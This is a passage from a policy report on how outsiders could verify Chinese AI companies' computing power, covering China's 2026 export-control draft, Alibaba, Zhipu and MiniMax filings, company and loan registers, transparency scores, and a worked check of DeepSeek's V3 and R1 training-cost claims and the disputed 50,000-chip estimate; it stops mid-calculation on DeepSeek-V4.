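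The limits on size and on training would catch different models. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, a model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a small part of themselves at a time, and *N* then counts only the parameters in use. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need

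6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

less than a tenth of the limit. It would still qualify on size. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 289 days on the 10,000 H200s of the earlier example, so a company that crossed that line in a few months would need several times as many chips.

The third measure is less objective than the article makes it sound. Someone has to choose which ranking to use, and a model can drop out of the top ten because foreign companies have released better ones.

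#### Open-source releases

Open weights are one of the best sources of evidence about Chinese AI, and the draft would place few restrictions on them. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that exports through open-sourcing would get automatic licences, so companies could in effect report a release and proceed. Technology that is already public needs no licence.

However, a new model isn't public until its developer posts it, so the first release of a model above the thresholds would have to go through the ministry once, even if approval took only moments. That would give Beijing notice of major releases and a chance to stop one. Beijing could also withdraw an automatic licence more easily than it could restrict releases that had never needed one. The licence could not authorise technology on the banned list, such as a model trained on core data.

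Companies that found the licences troublesome could keep their weights in China and sell access to the models over the internet, which the draft does not restrict. Foreigners could then still use the models but would lose the chance to inspect them.

#### Registration before the rules are final

Until the catalogue is final, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control. They must state the exporter, the recipient, the country, the technology and its use, and the expected price, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The requirement also covers deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. If it had existed in 2025, a company in Manus's position would probably have had to register before its technology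 left China, rather than being ordered to unwind a sale months later.

The first reported cases came within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open-source releases and licensing abroad. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) notes that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Yuyuan Tantian had an interest in calming foreign customers, but if its report is right, registration delayed the two companies by a few days at most.

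Registration also suggests that the commerce ministry knew little about these exports beforehand. The spokesperson said one purpose was to learn about demand for technology exports, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Officials who supervised the laboratories day to day would not need registration to learn which models were going abroad. Another agency might know more than the commerce ministry does.

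The register will help Beijing, but not foreigners, see more of what Chinese companies are doing. In a slowdown agreement, China could later offer to share entries about the largest models, which companies would already have had to measure against the thresholds. The register would not include models that a company uses only internally.

Governments elsewhere also restrict private AI companies without running them. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later lifted the restrictions.

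### How much companies can bargain

The draft followed months of negotiation. Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access behind closed doors since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies the commerce ministry consulted, and reports a further aim of preventing Western buyers from acquiring China's leading start-ups. The July talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

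Companies warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and drive away foreign users, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The October draft came out near the milder end of the range. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries since the first version, and that the published text reflected many of the companies' requests. The lawyers said companies next wanted clearer guidance on how to comply.

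The lawyers' account may overstate the companies' influence, since it was published by a state-affiliated outlet that wanted to show a government willing to listen. Beijing also had its own reasons to regulate open-source releases lightly, because they spread Chinese technology abroad. Still, the companies had some bargaining power because the ministry needed what they knew about their models and markets. They used it to negotiate the terms of a rule that the state had already decided to make. Manus, which tried to leave instead of negotiating, did worse.

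### Who in government decides

"Beijing" in these cases is several agencies. The internet regulator supervises content and holds most of the known golden shares. The planning agency unwound the Manus sale. The commerce and science ministries issued the export draft, and the planning agency was also involved in the earlier talks. City and provincial governments have invested in some of the start-ups and would lose money from anything that hurt those companies.

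These bodies have different interests, but there is little direct evidence that they have fought over AI companies. China's legal system limits how far a local government can depart from national policy. Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of policy up to May 2026, that national rules override local ones and that the current Five-Year Plan binds government bodies throughout the country. Local governments mostly adapt and carry out national policy. A city that had invested in Moonshot could lobby against a halt or enforce it slowly, but could not legally overrule it.

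The plan steers public money and officials' priorities, which is much looser direction than assigning projects to laboratories. Jernite and colleagues describe a policy that expects many developers to compete. They counted 15 Chinese organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States, where more of the leading developers keep their weights private. Managing the daily research of 15 rivals would take a large technical staff, and the agencies with documented powers over them have used those powers on content, ownership and exports. A halt to training would be a new kind of order, which no agency has yet given in public.

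## What the firms must disclose, and to whom

How much an AI company has to publish depends mainly on where it has sold shares. Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong, so it files an annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts through the Hong Kong exchange. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no listed shares and file with neither, so their revenue, losses and chip purchases stay private unless somebody leaks them.

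Securities rules exist to protect investors, who want to know about profits and risks. They don't require a company to disclose how many chips it has, so outsiders have to estimate the number from its spending, usually imprecisely.

### Alibaba's annual report

Alibaba (2026) filed its latest annual report on 20 May 2026 on Form 20-F, which the SEC requires from many foreign companies. Its capital spending in the year to 31 March was 126.1 billion yuan (US$18.3 billion), up from 86.0 billion the year before and 32.1 billion the year before that. These totals combine computers and data centres for the cloud business with warehouses, land and offices.

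If *K* is the total, *f* the fraction that went on AI computing and *p* the cost of each chip once installed, the number of chips bought is

*N* = *fK*/*p*.

Only *K* comes from the report. Suppose *f* was between 40 and 80 per cent, and *p*, including a share of the servers, network and building, was between US$20,000 and US$50,000. Alibaba could then have bought between about 146,000 and 731,000 chips in the year, and we can't tell from this calculation which kind they were.

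The trend in Alibaba's spending is more useful than the level. Spending almost quadrupled in two years, and in March the company had contracts for another 54.1 billion yuan of capital purchases, 19 per cent more than a year earlier. If Alibaba promised to stop expanding, these figures should fall, and it would have to deceive its auditor to fake them.

Alibaba tells investors that American export controls have already hurt its access to chips and data-centre services, and that in September 2025 China's internet regulator asked technology companies to stop buying certain chips. It gives no figures for either warning. In a company announcement, Alibaba did say that it had installed more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu chips on its public cloud. More than 60 per cent of the computing capacity of T-Head, its chip-design subsidiary, was serving outside customers. A company has much more reason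 to publicise chips it designs itself than to disclose how many Nvidia chips it has.

#### Government and party influence

Alibaba warns in its annual report that the government "may intervene in or influence our operations" by adopting and enforcing rules. The company adds that the government publishes some policies and internal rules late or not at all, and may apply them retroactively, so Alibaba could break one without knowing. Lawyers write warnings like these about possible government actions to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what officials have done.

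Alibaba defines "PRC government" as the central government, its local subdivisions and their organs, without mentioning the Communist Party. The US Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 does require disclosures about the party from companies whose auditors American inspectors cannot fully inspect. These companies must name any party officials on their boards and say whether their articles of association contain text from a party charter. Alibaba no longer has to disclose this because the inspectors now have access to its auditor, so its entry under this heading is "Not applicable".

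Beijing granted that access when refusing threatened its companies' US listings, which is relevant to any future agreement on AI. In December 2021 the American audit regulator reported that it could not fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Under the 2020 law, companies could be barred from US exchanges if this continued, and the SEC put Alibaba on its list in August 2022. The two countries' regulators then signed a protocol, and that December the American regulator announced that it had obtained complete access. It later reported deficiencies in some of the firms' work. Audit papers are less sensitive than AI laboratories, though, and Alibaba warns that the access may not last.

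#### A company held together by contracts

Alibaba's listed parent owns no shares in some of the Chinese companies it runs. China restricts foreign ownership in certain industries, so Chinese citizens, mostly senior Alibaba managers, own these companies instead. Accountants call them variable interest entities. An Alibaba subsidiary lends the owners money. The owners pledge their shares to the subsidiary and let it choose who votes those shares. The companies pay almost all of their profit to Alibaba as service fees. No Chinese court has yet tested these contracts.

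One of the companies is Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd., and the annual report names the four people at the end of its ownership chain. The main variable interest entities held 43.9 billion yuan of property, equipment and intangible assets in March 2026, up from 18.4 billion a year earlier. New data-centre equipment could explain the increase, but the figure doesn't separate servers from the companies' other assets of these kinds.

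### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

The accounts of a young company with low sales and heavy spending reveal more than Alibaba's do, because computing is a larger share of its spending. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan (US$329 million) on revenue of US$27.3 million in the first half of 2025, and that computing was a major cause of the loss. Zhipu's full-year revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan and its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

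Added together, the full-year figures imply costs of about 3.9 billion yuan, or roughly US$550 million. Renting one chip for US$2 an hour, day and night, costs US$17,520 a year. Even if Zhipu had spent its whole budget on rent, it could have afforded

550,000,000 / 17,520 ≈ 31,000 chips.

The true number of chips must be lower, since Zhipu also pays its staff. If chips rented for US$1 an hour, the ceiling would double. Any chips Zhipu bought outright would complicate the estimate, because the accounts spread their cost over several years. The ceiling is still useful to someone looking for a hidden project, because Zhipu could hardly have run 200,000 modern chips that year unless somebody else was paying. If a city lent it computing power cheaply or for free, Zhipu could exceed the ceiling with little trace in its accounts.

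MiniMax shows how the same method can go wrong. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reports a 2024 net loss of US$465 million on revenue of US$30.5 million. MiniMax blamed research, AI infrastructure and "fair value losses on financial liabilities". Fair value losses arise when a start-up's valuation rises. The special shares it has issued to investors count as a debt, and the company records a loss when that debt grows, although no money has left the company. MiniMax spent US$189 million on research and development that year, about 41% of the net loss. At US$2 an hour, that sum would rent at most about 10,800 chips for a year.

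Hong Kong's rules on deals with major shareholders also reveal something about companies' computing. Because Alibaba owns a large stake in MiniMax, MiniMax had to describe its contract for Alibaba's cloud services, which it has used since 2022. The contract runs to the end of 2028. The rules also require an annual cap on payments under such a contract, so investors can see the most MiniMax expects to spend there. The rules would not have required this disclosure if the cloud provider owned no MiniMax shares.

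Commercial information gives some clues about how many chips the companies have. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu and MiniMax had both raised the prices they charge software developers, because demand was strong and their computing capacity was limited. Neither company seems to have had many idle chips, although either could have been reserving some for training. In its results for 2025, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas, Zhipu claims that its models run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones. That suggests Chinese chips matter to its business, but efficiency doesn't show how many of them it has.

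Listed companies must also keep investors updated on how they use the money they raise. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu planned to spend about 70 per cent of the HK$5 billion from its Hong Kong offering on developing general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028.

### Company and loan registers

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts, so outsiders have to start with the Chinese company registry, which records an operating company's shareholders, licences and legal representative. Searchers need the company's legal name, which, as WireScreen notes, often has nothing to do with the brand. Companies also file annual reports through the registry but may withhold their assets, revenue and profit from the public. The registry does not list equipment, but it can still provide leads, such as a new subsidiary in a region known for data centres.

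The credit centre of China's central bank runs a national online register of equipment leases and loans secured on movable property. A lender that takes servers as security registers its claim there so that it comes ahead of other creditors if the borrower fails. The lender has a reason to describe the servers precisely, and anyone who opens an account can search by the borrower's name. An entry might therefore give the model and number of a private company's machines, which no other Chinese public record routinely does.

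Nobody verifies these entries before they appear, however, and some lenders describe the collateral vaguely. Analysts disagree about one record concerning Moonshot. The register also misses companies that buy their chips with cash, borrow without collateral or rent computing as a service. Alibaba, for example, raised about US$3.2 billion in September 2025, partly to strengthen its cloud infrastructure, but the notes it sold were unsecured, so the register would list no servers as collateral for them.

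### Filings the public never sees

Chinese officials receive far more information than they publish. AI companies submit security assessments and export registrations, and the foreign-exchange authority keeps a record of offshore holdings. Residents of mainland China who set up or control a foreign company to raise money must register it through a bank. Alibaba told its investors that it may not know who all its mainland owners are. For a company like Moonshot, whose offshore shareholders are private, the authority's files could supply much of the ownership information that foreign researchers lack.

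Under Chinese rules against the reach of foreign laws, a company must also report to the commerce ministry within 30 days if such a law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The rules seem to cover a Chinese developer that loses access to a Malaysian data centre because of the new American rule on remote computing. Beijing would learn from its report how much the developer had relied on that data centre.

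Chinese customs officers also see declarations for chips that enter the country legally. American exporters declare the same shipments to the US government, so the two governments' records should match. If both agreed to compare them, they could count legal imports fairly well without inspecting any buildings. Neither set of records would include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

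### Papers and transparency scores

Companies volunteer much of the best public information about training. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model, published in December 2024, gave the type and number of chips and the hours that the final training run took, but left out the cost of earlier experiments. Safety reports are less useful here because they mostly cover tests of what a model will do and include little about the machines that trained it.

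*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. It was the first edition to include Chinese companies.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
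| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The other four companies in the middle group must therefore have averaged about

(7 × 36 − 3 × 30) / 4 ≈ 40.

Meta lost 29 points in a year, half its score, so it finished near 30, and the two Chinese companies must also have averaged about 30. That average puts the Chinese companies about ten points behind Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and well ahead of xAI, which scored 14.

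The gap is smaller still on the questions that matter here. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models. Computing was among the topics that companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Energy figures would have given outsiders a good way to check a company's claims about a training run.

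Nine of the hundred questions concern computing. They cover the size and length of the final training run, the chips it used, who provided them, the computing spent on experiments, and how the company divides its computing power among its teams. The last of these would be very useful to an inspector checking a slowdown. None of the nine covers the largest unknown, the total number of chips a company has, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing it.

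The index has weaknesses as a comparison between countries. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index's researchers had to write the disclosure reports for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, while Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta submitted their own. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score much higher, so Anthropic is the fairest comparison for the two Chinese companies. The scores are also based on models that are now several generations old, including Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.

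The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because of new questions and partly because some companies stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6 × 10²³ operations for training in 2024 but withheld the figure a year later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still listed computing resources among the major gaps. Companies in China and elsewhere can later withhold anything they disclose voluntarily.

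### Laws that restrict disclosure

Chinese companies face legal risks that American ones mostly do not. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which it does not define. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked.

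Separate rules from 2023 require Chinese companies that list abroad to get approval before they give foreign regulators, banks or auditors anything that contains state secrets or a government agency's work secrets. Auditors must keep their working papers for these companies in mainland China unless officials approve moving them out.

Privacy law is a weaker obstacle. Jernite and colleagues write that under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company may need a certificate or contract before it sends personal data abroad. Later rules exempted most transfers that officials consider low-risk, and the number of chips in a data centre isn't personal data.

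Foreign researchers have had trouble reaching even public records. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese staff. Around the same time Wind, a large Chinese data provider, stopped giving some foreign customers access to company-registry information. Some access remained, since Sayari and WireScreen were still tracing shareholders afterwards and Chinese reporters covered DeepSeek's new registrations in detail. But foreigners now depend more on a few specialist firms and on journalists whom Beijing can silence.

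None of these laws explicitly bans a company from stating how many chips it has. Alibaba has published a figure for its own chips, and DeepSeek has published one for a single training run. Vague laws probably discourage disclosure more than specific ones would, because a cautious lawyer can always advise against publishing. That advice also suits a company that has ordinary commercial reasons for silence or that obtained chips in breach of American rules, and outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons explains a company's silence.

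### American developers

Private American companies don't have to disclose much either. US law does not generally require them to publish accounts, and Delaware, where many of them are incorporated, keeps no public list of shareholders. A company that raises money privately usually sends the SEC a short notice of how much it sold, without naming the buyers. So while both were private, the public could look up the registered shareholders of DeepSeek's operating company but not those of Anthropic.

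Other American sources resemble the Chinese ones. Lenders file notices of secured loans in state registers, and the notices can describe equipment. Listed suppliers also reveal some of what their private customers buy. For example, when the cloud company CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it disclosed a contract with OpenAI worth up to US$11.9 billion.

California now requires more disclosure about safety. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to state officials. It does not require them to publish their chip holdings. The United States has a bigger advantage outside disclosure law, because its courts can force a company to hand over internal documents and its government cannot easily stop the press from printing them.

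Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, made it much clearer who controls the company. A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Three months earlier, registry entries and leaks had shown outsiders roughly how Liang controls DeepSeek.

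Companies must keep disclosing information after they go public. A company listed in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and shorter accounts every quarter. It must also file its most important contracts, though it can black out sensitive terms. For an AI developer, these may include contracts for computing power. DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai, where companies also report quarterly and the exchange publishes its questions to applicants along with their answers. If the listing goes ahead, DeepSeek will have to give investors its first audited figures for research spending.

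## The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's most detailed statement about its computing power is still a few lines in its December 2024 paper on V3. In January 2025 those lines set off an argument about whether the company was hiding most of its chips. Much of the argument arose because people confused the chips DeepSeek used for one training run with all the chips it had.

### What DeepSeek claimed

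The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at US$2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
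| Teaching it to handle longer texts | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | US$0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | US$5.576 million |

The US$2 is an assumed rental price. Buying 2,048 such chips with their servers would have cost tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek also said that the total left out its earlier research and experiments.

Many people missed these qualifications when R1 came out on 20 January 2025. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) presented the figure of under US$6 million as the cost of R1. In the same article, the investor Gavin Baker objected that only a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research could do a run this cheaply. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent.

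### Checking the training run

The first check is how long the run took:

2,788,000 / 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

The main training accounts for 54 of those days. Five months later, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens also takes 54 days. The researchers work at DeepSeek, so the match shows only that the company's figures are consistent with each other.

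The number of operations follows from the rule used earlier, with *N* counting only the parameters in use:

*C* ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The main training took 2,664,000 chip-hours, or about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Each chip must therefore have done about 343 trillion useful operations a second. An H800 can in theory do 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 35 per cent of that peak.

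For the same run, Zhao and colleagues give 39 per cent. They count about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of thumb, which leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* gives 23 per cent for that run, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is higher.

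A comparison with Meta shows that this speed is ordinary. Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on about 15 trillion tokens, 11 times as many hours as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3. Meta's chips therefore each did about 328 trillion operations a second, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed far less arithmetic, not because DeepSeek's chips ran at an unbelievable speed.

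Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost. If anything, it thought the run was expensive for a model of this design, which it attributed to the difficulty of moving data between chips that each hold different parts of the model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar answer, using general formulas for training compute to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours.

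Anyone can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but outsiders can't confirm how many tokens DeepSeek used, as Dario Amodei noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If the true number were 30 trillion, the run would have needed twice as many operations and, at the same speed, twice as many chip-hours. The arithmetic therefore shows that DeepSeek's account is plausible but doesn't prove it.

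### Fifty thousand chips

The best-known accusation came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025) places his remarks at Davos on 23 January. Wang told CNBC that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and couldn't discuss them because they breached American export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Neither gave evidence, and DeepSeek's silence about H100s wasn't evidence either, because it would have been just as silent if it had none.

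A week later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) noted that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s, because the total included H800s and H20s. The German technology site heise suggested that Wang had mistaken all the Hoppers for H100s. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in a footnote.

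Counting all of DeepSeek's chips as H100s roughly doubles the estimate of its computing power. The table below converts SemiAnalysis's numbers for each chip type, as heise reported them, into H100 equivalents based on peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Number | Peak speed, trillion operations a second | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 |
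| H20 | 30,000 | 148 | 4,490 |
| A100 (older than Hopper) | 10,000 | 312 | 3,150 |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,640 |

The 50,000 Hoppers alone are equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, half the number Wang claimed. This conversion slightly undervalues the H20, which has fast memory and is better suited to running models for users than to training them.

#### How good is the estimate?

SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about US$1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at US$944 million. That is roughly US$27,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and, if the operating cost covers four years, about 45 cents per chip-hour. Both rates are reasonable, but SemiAnalysis calculated the totals from its estimate of the number of chips, so they add no evidence for that estimate. It said it was confident of a much lower figure, more than US$500 million spent on chips.

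The evidence is stronger for some types of chip in the table than for others. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought the A100s in 2021, before the export controls began. It is easy to believe that DeepSeek had the H800s, because Nvidia could legally sell them to China for about a year. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen put Nvidia's sales to China in that period at more than US$9 billion. Even at US$30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would have been about 3 per cent of that.

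The number of H20s is less certain. Patel and colleagues mention that DeepSeek had ordered many more of them, and it isn't clear how many had arrived. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis for a more cautious figure of at least 20,000 Hoppers, split evenly between H100s and H800s, which leaves out all 30,000 H20s.

The H100s are the most disputed chips. The United States never allowed their sale to China, so DeepSeek could have owned them only through smuggling. Nvidia stated that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. Amodei, who runs a competitor and wants tighter controls, used the estimate in his argument but wrote that nobody could be certain it was true.

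Zhao and colleagues give another reason for doubt. DeepSeek built V3's network so that it could connect up to 16,384 chips, but installed "just over two thousand" because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A company with 10,000 spare H800s would presumably have connected more of them. But the chips may have been elsewhere, since SemiAnalysis says High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared them and kept them in several places. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's job advertisements also offered access to tens of thousands of chips, though recruiters have reasons to exaggerate.

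On this evidence, DeepSeek probably had many more than 2,048 chips. An estimate of 20,000 Hoppers is better supported than one of 50,000, and there is almost no support for the claim that it had 50,000 H100s specifically.

### One run and a whole fleet

Some press coverage treated SemiAnalysis's estimate as a refutation of DeepSeek's paper. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, for example, set the US$1.6 billion of hardware against the US$6 million run. But a company can own 60,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them. V3's run would have taken only about 1 per cent of what SemiAnalysis's fleet could do in a year:

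2,788,000 / (27,640 × 8,760) ≈ 0.012.

AI companies spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies, using the listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

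| Company | Research computing in about a year | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US$5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | US$216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | US$141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to guess.

These shares explain only part of the gap between DeepSeek's run and its supposed fleet. If V3 took between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of DeepSeek's research computing for a year, the year's total would have cost between US$25 million and US$58 million. At US$2 an hour, that would rent between 1,400 and 3,300 chips all year. Even doubling the total to allow for DeepSeek's other models gives fewer than 7,000 chips.

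If the fleet had 50,000 chips, something else would have to account for the rest. High-Flyer used some chips for trading, and DeepSeek needed others to serve its users. Many of the H20s may have arrived late in the year, or DeepSeek may have done an unusual amount of experimentation. SemiAnalysis may also have counted too many chips. The two claims are compatible, but the normal ratio of research to final runs is not evidence for the 50,000 figure.

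An inspector checking a slowdown would learn from the V3 paper that DeepSeek had at least 2,048 H800s for about two months. The paper doesn't establish an upper limit on DeepSeek's chips, and all of it could be true even if DeepSeek was also running a much larger secret project on other machines.

### Why a strong model doesn't reveal its maker's chips

Some sceptics inferred from R1's quality that DeepSeek must have had more chips than it admitted. This assumes that a given level of ability takes a fixed amount of computing, but the amount falls every year as developers find better methods. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3 70B took about twice as many operations to train as V3 and scores well below it, mostly because V3 has a newer design.

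If methods improve by a factor *g* each year, a level of ability that once took *C*₀ operations takes

*C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Amodei guessed that *g* was about 4, while research by his team in 2020 had put it at about 1.68. Over two years, the first value cuts the requirement by a factor of 16 and the second by less than 3. An outsider who tried to work out a developer's computing from its model's test scores could be wrong by a factor of nearly six from this uncertainty alone. On Amodei's figure, V3's low cost was roughly what anyone should have expected by the end of 2024.

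Distillation further weakens the inference. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This transfers some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the computing that produced it.

DeepSeek demonstrated this by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9, so a very small model can't learn everything this way. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough for this kind of training, which is less than 0.03 per cent of the amount of text used to train V3.

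Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The copied skills can also be narrow, and a developer still needs its own trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning. A Chinese company might therefore match an American model with a fraction of the computing, but a company with hardly any chips would struggle to keep up through distillation.

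#### The accusations

Baker argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek probably couldn't have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. DeepSeek responded to part of this claim in a paper in *Nature* that September. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports DeepSeek's explanation that V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had picked them up by accident while collecting text from the web. This is possible, since the web contained a lot of such text by 2024, but outsiders would need the training data to check it.

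In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Denain and Wu, it attributed the largest campaign, of more than 13 million exchanges, to MiniMax. Epoch AI thinks those exchanges could have given MiniMax as much as 100 billion tokens, far more than the Qwen experiment needed.

The US government followed on 8 September, when three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build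 competing models.

The important disagreement is about how much distillation helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the best evidence is American companies' records of who used their models and how much. From those records, the companies could tell that a developer had collected millions of answers, but not what it did with them or how many chips it had.

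### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

When DeepSeek released R1, it gave no figures for the extra training that had turned V3 into a reasoning model. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek withheld them because they would have shown that it had more chips than it had disclosed. Epoch AI estimated the computation for the first phase of this training by assuming about 8,000 steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts at each question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, or about 2.1 trillion tokens in all. At 8 operations per token for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about US$1 million overall.

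DeepSeek's *Nature* paper put the cost of training R1 at US$294,000 on 512 H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At US$2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days with all 512 chips running. Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times as high, though it had warned that its guess at the number of questions could be double the true number. If DeepSeek's figure is right, R1 did not need a large stock of undisclosed chips, and even a careful outside estimate can be this far off when the developer withholds a few settings.

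DeepSeek disclosed less about its machines for its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the size of the larger version, V4-Pro, as 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion in use at a time, and the training text as 33 trillion tokens. The operations come to

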